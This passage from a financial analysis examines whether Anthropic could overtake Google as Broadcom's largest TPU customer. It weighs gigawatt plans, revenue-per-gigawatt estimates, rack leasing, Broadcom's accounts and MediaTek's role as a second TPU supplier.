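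The entries for operators rest on the general description of Anthropic Direct. Anthropic has not published a list of which contractor runs which TPUs.

### Racks or chips

In 2025 Tan said both of Anthropic's orders were for racks. Broadcom has since reportedly changed to supplying only the chips. The change would affect Broadcom's revenue more than Anthropic's computing power. Broadcom buys many of a rack's parts from other companies, so when it sells a whole rack, it records the price of those parts as revenue but earns a thin margin on them. If it sells only its chips and networking parts, its revenue is smaller but its profit margin is higher.

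Analysts' estimates are consistent with a switch from whole racks to Broadcom's own parts. The bank Mizuho expected Broadcom to receive $21 billion from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. Mizuho made these estimates when the plan was one gigawatt in 2026 and about 3.5 in 2027, so they imply that Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt would fall from $21 billion to about $12 billion. Rasgon's estimate in September was similar, at $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt. The new generation of chips doesn't explain the drop, because Tan says that revenue per gigawatt stays fairly level between generations.

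Tan said in June that the first gigawatt of Meta's order "includes XPUs and our networking", and he did not mention racks. A chips-only sale to Anthropic would make its order more like Meta's.

The June financing is consistent with this, even though AI XPV Platform was formed to buy racks. The racks were for the 2026 deployment, which Anthropic had ordered in that form in 2025. Broadcom could have delivered them and still have agreed to supply only chips from 2027.

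Even after such a change, someone has to build the racks, because a TPU is useless without memory, power and cooling. A manufacturer could buy the chips from Broadcom, assemble the racks and sell them to a financing company, which would lease them to Anthropic. The financing would be much larger than Broadcom's revenue because it would cover complete racks, while Broadcom would have sold only the chips.

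The size of the later lease suggests that Anthropic will keep getting complete systems. If the $125.2 billion covers the 3.5 gigawatts announced in April, it comes to about $36 billion per gigawatt, close to the June financing of about $35 billion for one gigawatt. If it covers the five gigawatts now planned for 2027, it comes to $25 billion per gigawatt. Both results are more than twice Rasgon's estimate of what Broadcom earns, and the $125.2 billion does not include interest. Rijo's description of the contracts also fits complete systems, since one of the blacked-out items is the price of a whole "chip pod".

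Sources disagree on the total. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, puts Anthropic's Broadcom leases at $161.2 billion, $36 billion more than KSL and Forlini report. Interest could explain the difference. The 2026 racks could also explain it, since their financing was about that size, if Rijo's figure includes them and the lower one does not.

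If Broadcom owns complete racks and leases them to Anthropic, its revenue should reflect the price of the complete rack, but Rasgon's estimate does not. The estimate is consistent with the leasing arrangement if a financing company ends up owning the racks, as in June, and Broadcom receives only the price of its parts. If Broadcom keeps the racks, its revenue from Anthropic would be much higher than Rasgon calculated, or would arrive more slowly. Under American accounting rules, a manufacturer that leases out its product records a sale at once if the lease transfers most of the product's value, and otherwise spreads the income over the lease term.

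Anthropic estimates in its prospectus that it will spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU computing between 2028 and 2031, according to Global Data Center Hub, but leaves this out of its table of commitments. At the same $25 billion to $36 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 3.5 to six gigawatts, while Tan expects to deploy ten for Anthropic in 2028 alone. Much of that deployment was therefore probably still a plan when Anthropic filed the prospectus in October, unless the hardware becomes far cheaper or other commitments in the table already cover part of it.

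### What Broadcom means by a customer

Google orders, pays for and uses the TPUs it runs Gemini on. With Anthropic, one company may order the chips, another may pay Broadcom for them, and Google may supply some of the same chips as a cloud service. Whether Anthropic can overtake Google depends on whether Broadcom's customer is defined as the company that orders the chips, the one that pays for them or the one that uses them.

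Using TPUs does not by itself make a company one of Broadcom's XPU customers. In December 2025 Tan named Apple, the AI developer Cohere and the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI) as companies that use TPUs through Google's cloud, but he did not include any of them among the five XPU customers he counted at the time. Anthropic was also using TPUs through Google's cloud, but Tan added it to the list only after it had placed an order.

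In September 2025, Tan said that Broadcom had begun to treat one of its prospects as a qualified customer because it had "released production orders to Broadcom." That prospect was Anthropic.

Broadcom can also count a company as its customer when another company pays the bill. AI XPV Platform buys the 2026 racks, yet Tan has never listed it among his XPU customers, and he attributes the whole gigawatt to Anthropic. Broadcom's quarterly report mentions "our customer" without naming it, and Cape Fear Advisors identify that customer as Anthropic. Broadcom's annual report groups sales by "end customer", which suggests that the company attributes sales to the business it made the product for, rather than to intermediaries.

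The best-supported meaning of "customer" is therefore the company that orders hardware from Broadcom for its own use or its own cloud service, regardless of who finances it. By this definition, the TPUs that Anthropic leases from AI XPV Platform or Broadcom count as Anthropic's, while those it rents from Google Cloud count as Google's.

Tan's ranking thus reflects who buys the most from Broadcom, not who uses the most TPUs. Some of the chips Google buys run Claude, so Anthropic could already have been using more of Broadcom's TPUs than it ordered itself. It could also become the largest user before it became the largest customer, or without ever doing so.

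Tan's gigawatts for Anthropic may include some that Google will buy and rent out. He told Curtis that the ten gigawatts for 2028 were "just for Anthropic", which rules out capacity for Google's own use but arguably not machines that Google rents to Anthropic. The April filing makes it unlikely that he is counting those machines, because in it Broadcom counted only the capacity that Anthropic would access "through Broadcom" and treated it as one part of a larger commitment. Tan's later figures appear to continue that count, although he has not said so. If he has since added the Google Cloud capacity, Google would have ordered and paid for some of the chips that put Anthropic in first place.

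## Whether the figures support the ranking

Tan ranked Anthropic first without giving gigawatts for Google or dollars for Anthropic, so outsiders have to estimate both. The ranking holds if Broadcom ships about three-quarters of Anthropic's five gigawatts in fiscal 2027, and a smaller share is enough if Google's deliveries run late too. The dollar value is far less certain, because the five gigawatts are worth between $57.5 billion and $150 billion depending on which price from the September call is used.

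### The gigawatts by customer

Tan discussed four of his six XPU customers individually and gave gigawatt figures for three of them. The plans below come from the transcript on StatementDog, and the totals come from Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon.

| Customer | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 10 more |
| OpenAI | No figure | 1.3 | Over 5 |
| Meta | Part of 3 through 2028 | Part of the same 3 | Part of the same 3 |
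| Google | Dollars only | "Multi-tens of billions" of dollars of TPUs a year | The same |
| Two other customers | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| All six, according to Rasgon | No figure | About 10 | About 20 |

Tan accepted Rasgon's totals and then spoke of 30 gigawatts for the six customers over the two years. Subtracting Anthropic's 5 gigawatts and OpenAI's 1.3 from the 10 for 2027 leaves 3.7 for Google, Meta and the two others. Tan had a one-gigawatt order from Meta in June. If Meta takes that gigawatt in 2027, Google can have at most 2.7.

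The gap is wider in 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI account for 15 of the 20 gigawatts, so Google, Meta and the two others share five, which is half of what Tan plans for Anthropic.

These ceilings are only as reliable as Rasgon's totals, which are round numbers and must include his own guess for Google. On the March call, he counted three gigawatts for Anthropic in 2027, one for OpenAI and two for Meta, then gave Google "at least" three because it should be bigger than Meta (24/7 Wall St., 2026). That put Anthropic and Google level. Tan has since raised Anthropic's figure from three to five, while Rasgon's total has risen from about nine to about ten. Even if Rasgon has underestimated Google by a gigawatt, its ceiling for 2027 would be 4.7, still slightly below Anthropic's five.

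### Two prices for a gigawatt

Rasgon divided Broadcom's revenue forecasts by his gigawatt figures and got $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt ($115 billion over 10 gigawatts and $230 billion over 20 both come to $11.5 billion). Tan did not dispute this. But later in the call, when Vijay Rakesh of Mizuho asked how revenue per gigawatt would change, Tan said Broadcom's share was $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt and would stay there.

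| Revenue per gigawatt | Anthropic's 5 gigawatts | Share of the $115 billion forecast | Gigawatts covered by $345 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11.5 billion (Rasgon) | $57.5 billion | 50% | 30 |
| $20 billion (Tan, low) | $100 billion | 87% | 17 |
| $30 billion (Tan, high) | $150 billion | 130% | 11.5 |

Tan's price, his customers' plans and his revenue forecast for fiscal 2027 cannot all be right. At his higher price, Anthropic alone would spend more than Broadcom expects to earn from all its AI customers. The lower price also conflicts with the forecast, because Anthropic and OpenAI together would spend $126 billion, not counting Google's purchases.

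He gave Rasgon a partial explanation. Broadcom was not predicting that all 30 gigawatts would go into production within the two fiscal years, because customers first need finished data centres. He expected the number to be "somewhat less", but was confident in the dollar figure of roughly $350 billion over two years.

But at Tan's price, 13 to 18.5 gigawatts, around half of what his customers plan, would have to wait until after fiscal 2028. That would leave 11.5 to 17 gigawatts, well below the "somewhat less" than 30 he described. A shortfall of 10% to 20% would be closer to his description. It would leave 24 to 27 gigawatts, and Broadcom would earn about $13 billion to $14 billion per gigawatt.

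Broadcom records most sales before the chips are in use, but that doesn't explain why Rasgon's figure is low. In a business that doubles every year, more chips should be waiting for a building at the end of a year than at the start, so the year's revenue would look high compared with the gigawatts that started running in it.

A more likely explanation is the difference between selling racks and selling chips. Anthropic's 2025 rack orders fall within Tan's range of $20 billion to $30 billion, while Rasgon's figure fits a sale of parts alone. Tan may have had rack sales in mind when he answered Rakesh, while the forecast for 2027 assumes that most customers buy only the parts. He said on the call that customers order chips "or in some cases" racks, but he did not give this as the reason for the gap, and he presented the range as Broadcom's normal level.

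The discrepancy also existed in March. Rasgon was then using about $20 billion per gigawatt, which made his nine gigawatts worth $180 billion, and he asked how that fitted with a forecast of "substantially more than $100 billion".

Tan's range is 50% to 75% of the competitor's $40 billion per gigawatt, which is also hard to reconcile with his claim that an XPU costs less than half as much as a GPU.

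For fiscal 2027, Rasgon's $11.5 billion per gigawatt is the better starting point because it's the only price at which the planned gigawatts add up to Broadcom's forecast. It also gives a believable result for Google. After Meta's three gigawatts, the two-year plans leave up to 5.7 gigawatts for Google and the two unnamed customers. At Rasgon's price, that is up to about $33 billion a year, which is a reasonable reading of "multi-tens of billions".

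### How many gigawatts Anthropic needs

If Broadcom earns the same amount per gigawatt from Google and Anthropic, the larger customer is the one that receives more gigawatts. If Google receives everything on time, and Meta and the two unnamed customers receive nothing in 2027, Google would get 3.7 gigawatts. Anthropic would pass it by receiving more than 74% of its planned five. If Meta takes its one gigawatt, that threshold falls to 2.7 gigawatts, or 54%.

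Dividing Google's spending by the revenue per gigawatt avoids the need for Rasgon's total. Tan's "multi-tens of billions" presumably means at least $20 billion a year but has no obvious upper limit, so the table uses several amounts. For each, it shows how many gigawatts Broadcom would have to ship to Anthropic in fiscal 2027 to match Google, and what share of the five gigawatts that would be.

| Google's purchases | At $11.5 billion per gigawatt | At $20 billion | At $30 billion |
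|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 1.7 (35%) | 1.0 (20%) | 0.7 (13%) |
| $30 billion | 2.6 (52%) | 1.5 (30%) | 1.0 (20%) |
| $40 billion | 3.5 (70%) | 2.0 (40%) | 1.3 (27%) |
| $50 billion | 4.3 (87%) | 2.5 (50%) | 1.7 (33%) |

At $11.5 billion per gigawatt, a fully supplied Anthropic would spend $57.5 billion, and Google would have to spend more than that to stay ahead. Anthropic's spending and $15 billion from OpenAI would leave $42.5 billion of Broadcom's forecast for all other customers, including Google. Google could spend even $50 billion only if Anthropic or OpenAI fell short of its plan, or if Broadcom beat its forecast.

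Tan's higher prices make first place in the table look easier for Anthropic to reach, but they also mean that many planned gigawatts don't ship, so the ranking can depend on whose deliveries are cut. At $20 billion per gigawatt, $115 billion pays for 5.75 of the 10 planned gigawatts. If Broadcom cut every customer's deliveries in the same proportion, Anthropic would receive about 2.9 gigawatts. It would still rank first, with half of the revenue, or $57.5 billion.

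If the whole shortfall fell on Anthropic, the other customers would receive their five gigawatts and Anthropic would get 0.75, worth $15 billion, leaving Google comfortably ahead. The amount Anthropic needs to pass Google depends on how much the remaining customers take. If OpenAI takes 1.3 gigawatts, Meta takes one and the two unnamed customers take none, 3.45 gigawatts remain for Google and Anthropic, and Anthropic would need just over half, about 1.7.

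If a lack of buildings limits deliveries, as Tan suggested, Anthropic's could well fall further short than Google's. Google has been building data centres for its own chips for years, while Anthropic's first dedicated site opened only in 2026. Anthropic also plans to go from one gigawatt to five in a single year.

All of this assumes that Broadcom books the full price when it delivers the hardware, which it may not do for equipment it leases to Anthropic itself. If accounting rules required it to spread the income evenly over a five-year lease, hardware delivered steadily through fiscal 2027 would earn, on average, half a year's rent by the end of that year. Five gigawatts priced at $57.5 billion would then bring in less than $6 billion, and Google would stay first by revenue even if every Anthropic chip arrived on time. Given his forecast for the ranking, Tan presumably doesn't expect this,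 and a sale to a financing company would avoid the problem. Still, the ranking by revenue depends on the form of the contracts as well as the number of chips.

### The choice of year

Tan said "we're talking about fiscal years" in his answer about the 30 gigawatts. If he meant the whole plan, the calculations above need no adjustment. But if Anthropic's five gigawatts are for calendar 2027, some of them could come after Broadcom's fiscal year ends on 31 October.

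If Broadcom delivered the five gigawatts evenly over 2027, a sixth would ship in November and December, leaving about 4.2 in fiscal 2027. That is enough even under the strict 74% test. But deliveries will probably speed up during the year, because Tan wants to deploy ten gigawatts in 2028. If Broadcom ships 0.5 gigawatts in the first quarter of 2027, then 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 in the following quarters, about 1.3 gigawatts would ship after October. The remaining 3.7 would put Anthropic level with Google's highest possible figure.

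Google's count would also lose November and December 2027, which reduces the effect. The delay between Broadcom shipping chips and customers switching them on reduces it further. If that delay were two months, the chips switched on between January and December 2027 would be the ones Broadcom sold between November 2026 and October 2027, almost exactly its fiscal 2027.

Some hardware from the 2026 plan may also count towards fiscal 2027. Broadcom expects $58 billion of AI revenue in fiscal 2026. If XPUs make up about 70% of that, they will bring in about $40 billion. Anthropic's two orders for Ironwood racks are worth $21 billion, which would leave about $19 billion for all other customers. Google could therefore be the larger XPU customer in fiscal 2026 only if Broadcom delivered or booked some of Anthropic's racks after the year ends on 1 November.

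Yet Tan spoke of Anthropic taking the lead in 2027. Broadcom may have been due to deliver some of those racks in November and December, which would add to Anthropic's total for fiscal 2027. This is plausible because the $11 billion order was for late 2026 and Tan planned to speed up Ironwood shipments in the quarter to 1 November. Alternatively, Broadcom may have earned less than $21 billion from the racks, perhaps because it supplied fewer of the parts. It is also possible that Anthropic had already overtaken Google in fiscal 2026 and Tan was describing its lead loosely.

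### XPUs with and without networking

Tan called Anthropic the largest XPU customer, but Rasgon's figure of $11.5 billion per gigawatt includes all AI revenue, not just XPUs. Networking parts made up 27% of Broadcom's AI revenue in the quarter to 2 August, and that share is unlikely to change much. MarketBeat reported in June that Tan expected networking to settle nearer 30% of AI revenue than 40%, and in September he expected it to grow as fast as XPUs.

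With 27% taken off, Broadcom would sell about $84 billion of XPUs in fiscal 2027, or $8.4 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic's five gigawatts would come to $42 billion. This figure is fairer to compare with Google's "multi-tens of billions", because Tan used those words for TPUs alone. If Google buys $30 billion of TPUs, Anthropic needs 3.6 gigawatts to match it, instead of 2.6. At $40 billion, Anthropic needs 4.8 gigawatts, or 95% of its plan.

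But $40 billion for Google would not fit the $84 billion forecast if everyone else received their chips on time. Anthropic would account for $42 billion and OpenAI for about $11 billion. That leaves $31 billion for Google, Meta and the two unnamed customers, so Anthropic would be at least $11 billion ahead of Google.

Adding networking back in would put Google ahead only if it bought over $11 billion more in networking parts than Anthropic did. That difference would be more than a third of the roughly $31 billion of these parts Broadcom would sell in total, some of them to companies that don't buy its XPUs. Google's long-term agreement includes networking, so a large purchase is conceivable, but Anthropic's chips have to be connected too.

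### What Broadcom's accounts show

None of these estimates appear in Broadcom's accounts, which combine its largest buyers into a single percentage. In Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report for the period to 3 May, the five largest end customers made up about 45% of revenue, or about $10 billion, compared with 40% a year earlier. AI semiconductor revenue was $10.8 billion, but the two figures may cover different sales, since some of the five may mainly buy other products.

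Broadcom gives a percentage of revenue for only one customer, a distributor that buys its products and resells them. Direct sales to this distributor rose from 29% of revenue to 42% in a year, or from about $4.4 billion to $9.3 billion a quarter. Total quarterly revenue grew by $7.2 billion over the same period, so about two-thirds of the growth came from sales to the distributor. Broadcom attributes the growth in its semiconductor business mainly to AI accelerators and AI networking, which suggests that a good part of its AI hardware is sold through the distributor.

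The ranking is hard to spot in Broadcom's accounts, even after the fact. American accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name that customer. If a distributor or AI XPV Platform places the order, that intermediary may appear as the customer.

Broadcom has named both Google and Anthropic in one filing, the Form 8-K of April 2026. It gave a figure in gigawatts for Anthropic but no dollar amount for either company. In the notes to its May accounts, it named neither company and described the June financing as an arrangement with "an investor partner" for the lease obligations of "a customer". Anthropic did name Broadcom in its prospectus, KSL reported.

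The $164.6 billion of firm orders that Broadcom held on 3 May show how much of the forecast was under contract, though they don't show the ranking either. Broadcom expected to turn about $49 billion of them into revenue within twelve months. It has since reported $16.7 billion of AI revenue for the first quarter of that period and forecast $21.7 billion for the second. Even if AI revenue stayed at $21.7 billion for the other two quarters, the twelve-month total would be almost $82 billion. The $49 billion of firm orders, which include software, would cover at most 60% of that.

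Firm orders covered a smaller share of forecast revenue after May 2027. The remaining $115 billion of orders was due after that date, while the forecasts imply about $300 billion of AI revenue between then and the end of fiscal 2028. The difference is not all speculative, because the order total excludes cancellable contracts, which Broadcom says customers generally don't cancel, and new orders have had seven months to arrive since May.

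It is also unclear how much of the $164.6 billion was Anthropic's. The total includes a long-term accelerator contract from the same quarter as the April announcements about Google and Anthropic. That contract is more likely to be Google's, because the other agreement depended on Anthropic's commercial success. If so, Google had the firmer contract in May, though Tan expects it to fall behind Anthropic.

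Broadcom's purchase commitments are better evidence that it believes the forecast. By 3 May, it had unconditionally committed to buy $55.2 billion of goods and services in fiscal 2027 and $72.9 billion in fiscal 2028, mainly inventory, so it would have to pay even if its customers were not ready for the chips. Its semiconductor business had a gross margin of about 67% in the quarter to 2 August, which means the goods cost it roughly a third of the selling price. At that ratio, $345 billion of AI revenue would require about $114 billion of purchases, and Broadcom had already committed to $128 billion. Some of that may be for other products, and XPUs probably cost more than a third of their price, but the amounts still support Tan's statement that he had "secured the supply". TPUs for Google and Anthropic need the same materials, so the purchases don't show which company will receive more TPUs.

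Anthropic's spending is also a poor guide to the ranking, because Anthropic pays for leased hardware over five years, while Broadcom can book the sale on delivery. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's bill for computing power at $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, across all its suppliers. A bill of that size doesn't rule out Anthropic becoming a $57.5 billion customer a year later. Before interest, $57.5 billion of hardware would cost Anthropic about $11.5 billion a year.

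Broadcom's annual report for fiscal 2027, due around the end of that year, should at least show whether it has a customer of this size. If revenue from software and non-AI semiconductors stays at the level Broadcom forecast for the quarter to 1 November, it will add about $52 billion to the $115 billion of AI revenue, for a total of about $167 billion. A $57.5 billion customer would make up 34% of that. Together with OpenAI, it would account for about 43%, nearly as much as Broadcom's five largest end customers combined in the spring of 2026.

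## Why Google would fall behind while buying more

Google can lose first place at Broadcom without cutting its orders, because Anthropic's are growing faster. Broadcom expects its AI revenue to double in fiscal 2027, so any customer whose purchases less than double would lose share. Suppose Google bought $20 billion of TPUs in fiscal 2026, about half of Broadcom's XPU revenue, and $25 billion in fiscal 2027. Its share would fall to about 30% even though its purchases rose by a quarter. Anthropic's five gigawatts would bring Broadcom about $42 billion in XPU sales at Rasgon's price, so Google would have to more than double its spending in a year to stay first.

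### Google's agreements with Broadcom

Google signed up for more Broadcom hardware in the same month that Anthropic did. On 6 April 2026, Broadcom disclosed two contracts with Google. One is a Long Term Agreement to develop and supply future generations of Google's custom TPUs. The other is a Supply Assurance Agreement to provide networking and other components for Google's next AI racks "through up to 2031".

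Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google's custom AI chips* (2026) applied the 2031 date to both contracts, although Broadcom's sentence most naturally ties it to the second. "Up to" makes 2031 a limit, so Google may stop buying sooner. The companies disclosed no financial terms. Broadcom did not call the TPU contract exclusive, and Google was already working with a second chip designer when it signed.

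In September, Tan said he planned to supply TPUs worth "multi-tens of billions of dollars" a year under the contract for several years. He expected Google's demand to keep growing in 2028 and 2029, and later generations that the two companies are developing now to meet it.

The research firm Omdia estimated that Google spent $6 billion to $9 billion on developing and manufacturing TPUs in 2024, according to TechNode's *Google partners with MediaTek for next gen TPU shifting orders from Broadcom* (2025). Even $20 billion a year, about the least that Tan's phrase can mean, would be more than double the top of that range.

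Google would still drop to third in 2028, when Tan expects OpenAI to take second place with over five gigawatts. This could happen even if Google bought almost five gigawatts' worth of TPUs from Broadcom. Meta is unlikely to push Google down to fourth, because Meta's three gigawatts are spread over the period to the end of 2028.

### MediaTek and the TPU 8t

Tan's ranking counts only what Google buys from Broadcom, and Google has started to buy TPUs from MediaTek as well. Reuters' *Chip designer MediaTek says AI demand growth will continue ‘for sure’* (2026) describes MediaTek as Taiwan's largest chip designer. The company built its business on smartphone processors. The technology publication The Information first reported MediaTek's partnership with Google in March 2025. Until then, Broadcom had handled the design services for TPUs.

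MediaTek's chip is the TPU 8t, the training version. Anthropic's 2027 order is for Broadcom's 8i, so MediaTek is competing for Google's spending but not, so far, for Anthropic's.

Google does more of the 8t's design itself. According to press reports relayed in gmt8press' *"Double supplier" strategy formed*, Google designs the 8t's computing cores, while MediaTek handles the input and output chips and the back-end work, including packaging. Broadcom designs the cores of the 8i.

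Google has several reasons to want an alternative to Broadcom. Peddie's *Ironwood chetyorka* mentions MediaTek's lower prices and the chance to spread cost and production risk over two suppliers. A second supplier presumably also helps Google negotiate with Broadcom.

Packaging is another reason. TSMC's advanced packaging lines are short of capacity, and MediaTek can also use a rival process from Intel, as Peddie (2026) notes in *MediaTek’s AI bets diverge across markets*. Google may also spread its orders across more suppliers. In *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role*, Liu (2026) describes a growing list of TPU partners and an industry debate about whether Broadcom and MediaTek will both lose orders.

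#### Which chip shipped first

Tan told analysts on 2 September that Broadcom was shipping the 8i ahead of MediaTek's 8t, "which in fact was initiated earlier". He cited this as evidence that such chips are hard to develop and that Broadcom has a wide lead over any competitor.

MediaTek's own account supports him that Broadcom shipped first. Its chief executive, Rick Tsai, said on 30 October that initial shipments of the company's first AI accelerator began in September (EconoTimes, *MediaTek Expects US$2.5 Billion From First AI Accelerator Program in Q4 2026*, 2026). Broadcom had begun production shipments of the 8i in the quarter that ended on 2 August, so it was between one and five months ahead. MediaTek shipped few of its accelerators in September, since *Shipped Chips* (Sean, 2026) reports that most were still in inventory in the third-quarter accounts.

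Tan's statement is the only evidence that the 8t started earlier. The March 2025 report shows that Google and MediaTek were working together by then, but it doesn't show when Broadcom began the 8i. Google announced the two chips together. If Broadcom started later and finished earlier, that would be good evidence of its speed, though the two chips are different designs and Google may have needed the 8i sooner.

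#### How much work is leaving Broadcom

Most of the available forecasts come from MediaTek and have risen during 2026. Tsai's earlier target was 10% to 15% of the 2027 market for custom data-centre chips. He raised it to a new range in July, as Liu (2026) reported in *MediaTek eyes high-single-digit revenue growth, 20% ASIC share by 2027*, and in October he set it at the top of that range. The December 2025 estimate below comes from market reports cited in TechNode's *MediaTek reportedly secures major orders for two generations of Google TPUs* (2025). MediaTek declined to comment on those reports.

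| Date | Whose estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Market reports, in TechNode | TSMC packaging capacity for MediaTek's Google chips to grow more than sevenfold by 2027 |
| 31 July 2026 | MediaTek, in Liu | $2 billion of custom-chip revenue in 2026, then 15% to 20% of an $80 billion market in 2027 |
| 30 October 2026 | MediaTek, in EconoTimes | $2.5 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026 and about $16 billion in 2027 |
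| 2026 | Counterpoint Research | One in four AI server shipments based on custom chips in 2028, measured by computing power |

MediaTek's fourth-quarter forecast is a fairly good guide because the quarter is so near. The company's total revenue was $5.17 billion in the third quarter, and it expected up to 32% more in the fourth as accelerator shipments sped up (Liu, 2026, *MediaTek raises ASIC outlook as fourth-quarter revenue could jump 32%*). At the top of that range, more than a third of MediaTek's sales would come from the accelerator in its first full quarter.

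Tsai's estimate of MediaTek's market share is probably too high, even if his revenue forecast is right. He puts the market at $80 billion in 2027, but Broadcom's forecast implies about $84 billion of XPU sales for Broadcom alone. MediaTek's $16 billion would be 16% of the two companies' combined sales of about $100 billion. Tsai may be defining the market more narrowly, for example by leaving out memory.

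All of the $16 billion should come from Google. MediaTek does not name its main customer, but Peddie puts Google at the centre of MediaTek's data-centre business, and a second customer will not bring in revenue until 2028. If Google also buys $25 billion to $30 billion of TPUs from Broadcom in 2027, MediaTek would get 35% to 39% of Google's TPU spending.

That is large enough to affect the ranking. Google's total would be $41 billion to $46 billion, about the same as the $42 billion of XPUs that Broadcom would sell to Anthropic. So Google could remain the largest buyer of TPUs in 2027 while falling to second place at Broadcom. The comparison is rough because MediaTek's forecast is for the calendar year, and the same chips might have cost Google more at Broadcom.

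MediaTek's share is unlikely to grow much through new designs before 2028. Taiwan's Commercial Times reported that design revisions had delayed a later Google chip, which might ship in the first quarter of 2028 (EconoTimes, *MediaTek-Linked Google TPU v9 Project May Ship in First Quarter of 2028*, 2026). Ten days later, MediaTek responded to the rumours by saying that its second project was on track for mass production in that same quarter (Liu, *MediaTek pins second ASIC project and customer to 2028*, 2026). Counterpoint Research had expected late 2027, so either the project has slipped by a few months or Counterpoint's date was too early.

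### Vivek Arya's question

On the September call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked Tan why Google was not taking more chips. He said Anthropic and OpenAI were to become Broadcom's two largest AI customers "even though Google continues to say they are supply constrained". He also asked how far the two laboratories could choose their own chips when they depended on cloud companies for buildings and money.

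According to StatementDog's transcript, Tan spent most of his answer on Anthropic and OpenAI. He said Broadcom's other four customers, including Google, were financially secure and could pay for their own hardware. He compared Anthropic and OpenAI to two geniuses in Outer Mongolia who need help to get to college. He said helping them was a good investment for Broadcom because each gigawatt could earn such a company $30 billion a year. He expected both to run their own data centres eventually, as Google does.

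Tan answered only half of Arya's question. He explained why Anthropic and OpenAI want so much hardware, but not why Google was not buying more. He did not dispute that Google was short of supply, and his answer rules out a shortage of money.

Arya did not say what Google was short of. A cloud company may be "supply constrained" because it lacks chips, memory, electricity or finished buildings. More TPUs from Broadcom would relieve only a shortage of chips.

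Google has a strong reason to want more TPUs. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said that Google recovers its investment in AI servers in less than two years, and in half that time when the servers use its own chips. Liu (2026), in *Google TPU pays back investment in 1 year*, infers a payback of under one year for TPU servers. Kurian is promoting his own company's chips, but if he is roughly right, weak demand is unlikely to explain Google's smaller orders.

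Google may be buying the additional chips from MediaTek. This explanation has the best evidence, because the 8t is shipping and MediaTek has repeatedly raised its forecasts. It explains much of the gap between Google's and Anthropic's purchases from Broadcom, but not why Google would still be short of supply after buying from both Broadcom and MediaTek.

Broadcom may also be unable to make enough chips, since Tan said demand for 2027 exceeded his forecast. Anthropic and Google are both waiting for the 8i, so in a shortage, chips delivered to Anthropic would be unavailable to Google. Tan did not indicate how Broadcom divides the chips between them.

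A third explanation is that Google has nowhere to put more chips. Anthropic has its own dedicated sites, so its chips may go into buildings that Google could not have used. But Tan was speaking about customers in general when he called finished sites a constraint. He gave no example of a late Google site, and Google has far more experience than Anthropic in building data centres.

Tan may also have estimated Google's purchases more cautiously than Anthropic's. Google's deliveries fall under a signed long-term agreement, whereas Tan has only "clear line of sight" to Anthropic's ten gigawatts in 2028. Google can pay for additional chips from its own cash, and Tan may have left such orders out. If so, new orders from Google would narrow the gap, but closing it in 2027 would be difficult because Broadcom has to reserve wafers and memory long before delivery.

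Google probably falls behind at Broadcom mostly because it also orders from MediaTek, and a shortage of parts or data center sites would explain why it cannot catch up by buying more. The evidence does not show which shortage matters more to Google. Google is giving up TPUs to Anthropic if the main shortage is parts, but Anthropic's orders affect it much less if the main shortage is sites.

### What Google gains and gives up

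Google has an interest in Anthropic's success even when Anthropic buys its TPUs from Broadcom. In March 2026, a few weeks before the TPU deals of 6 April, Google signed a hosting agreement with Anthropic and an agreement to invest in the company.

The hosting agreement guarantees the most money. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, and pay any shortfall. Anthropic can leave only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach. The minimum was about $114.5 billion in Anthropic's first prospectus (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*) and rose by almost $7 billion in the amended version a week later.

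Google is also one of the suppliers of the additional TPU capacity Anthropic expects to buy for 2028 to 2031. Anthropic has not said how much of that capacity Google will supply. Google will therefore earn money from Anthropic on some of the chips it buys from Broadcom, even though Tan's ranking counts them as Google's purchases.

Google owns shares in Anthropic, so it benefits if Anthropic uses its Broadcom chips well. Under the March agreement, Google bought about $10 billion of preferred shares without voting rights. Anthropic can ask for up to $20 billion more until December 2030, depending on its revenue over the previous twelve months and on conditions in certain computing agreements with third parties. Zinner does not identify those agreements. Anthropic had drawn none of this additional money by 30 June.

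Google may also buy up to $10 billion of Anthropic stock at its public offering price, and any purchase would reduce the $20 billion by the same amount. Anthropic had reported no such purchase by 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). The shares would be Class N stock, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as non-voting and held mainly by strategic business partners.

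The agreements limit Google's stake to 14.99%, unless Google waives the limit. At that maximum, every $100 billion added to Anthropic's value would be worth about $15 billion to Google. The stake gives Google a share of a rival's profits but no votes to influence the rival's decisions.

#### Payment for the design

It is less clear what Google earns as the TPU's designer when Broadcom supplies Anthropic. Google could charge a royalty on each chip, take a fee from Anthropic or get lower prices from Broadcom on its own orders. No public evidence shows that Broadcom or Anthropic pays Google for the design, and Broadcom did not mention such a payment when it announced the April agreements.

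Google may still be paid for the design. A royalty could be included in the price of each chip pod, which Rijo reported is among the terms Anthropic blacked out in its published contracts. It could also appear in an unpublished contract between Google and Broadcom.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, began to record revenue from selling TPU systems in the quarter to 30 June 2026, according to EconoTimes. However, selling complete systems is different from charging a fee for the design, and the revenue may come from customers other than Anthropic.

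Google would benefit from Anthropic's orders even if it earned no fee on them. It spends heavily on designing each generation of TPUs and writing the software, and larger production runs make that work more useful to Broadcom and other suppliers. Anthropic's engineers also have to make large models run well on TPUs, and Google can cite the results when it offers the chips to other companies. These benefits are plausible, but nobody has estimated their size.

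#### The cost of supplying a rival

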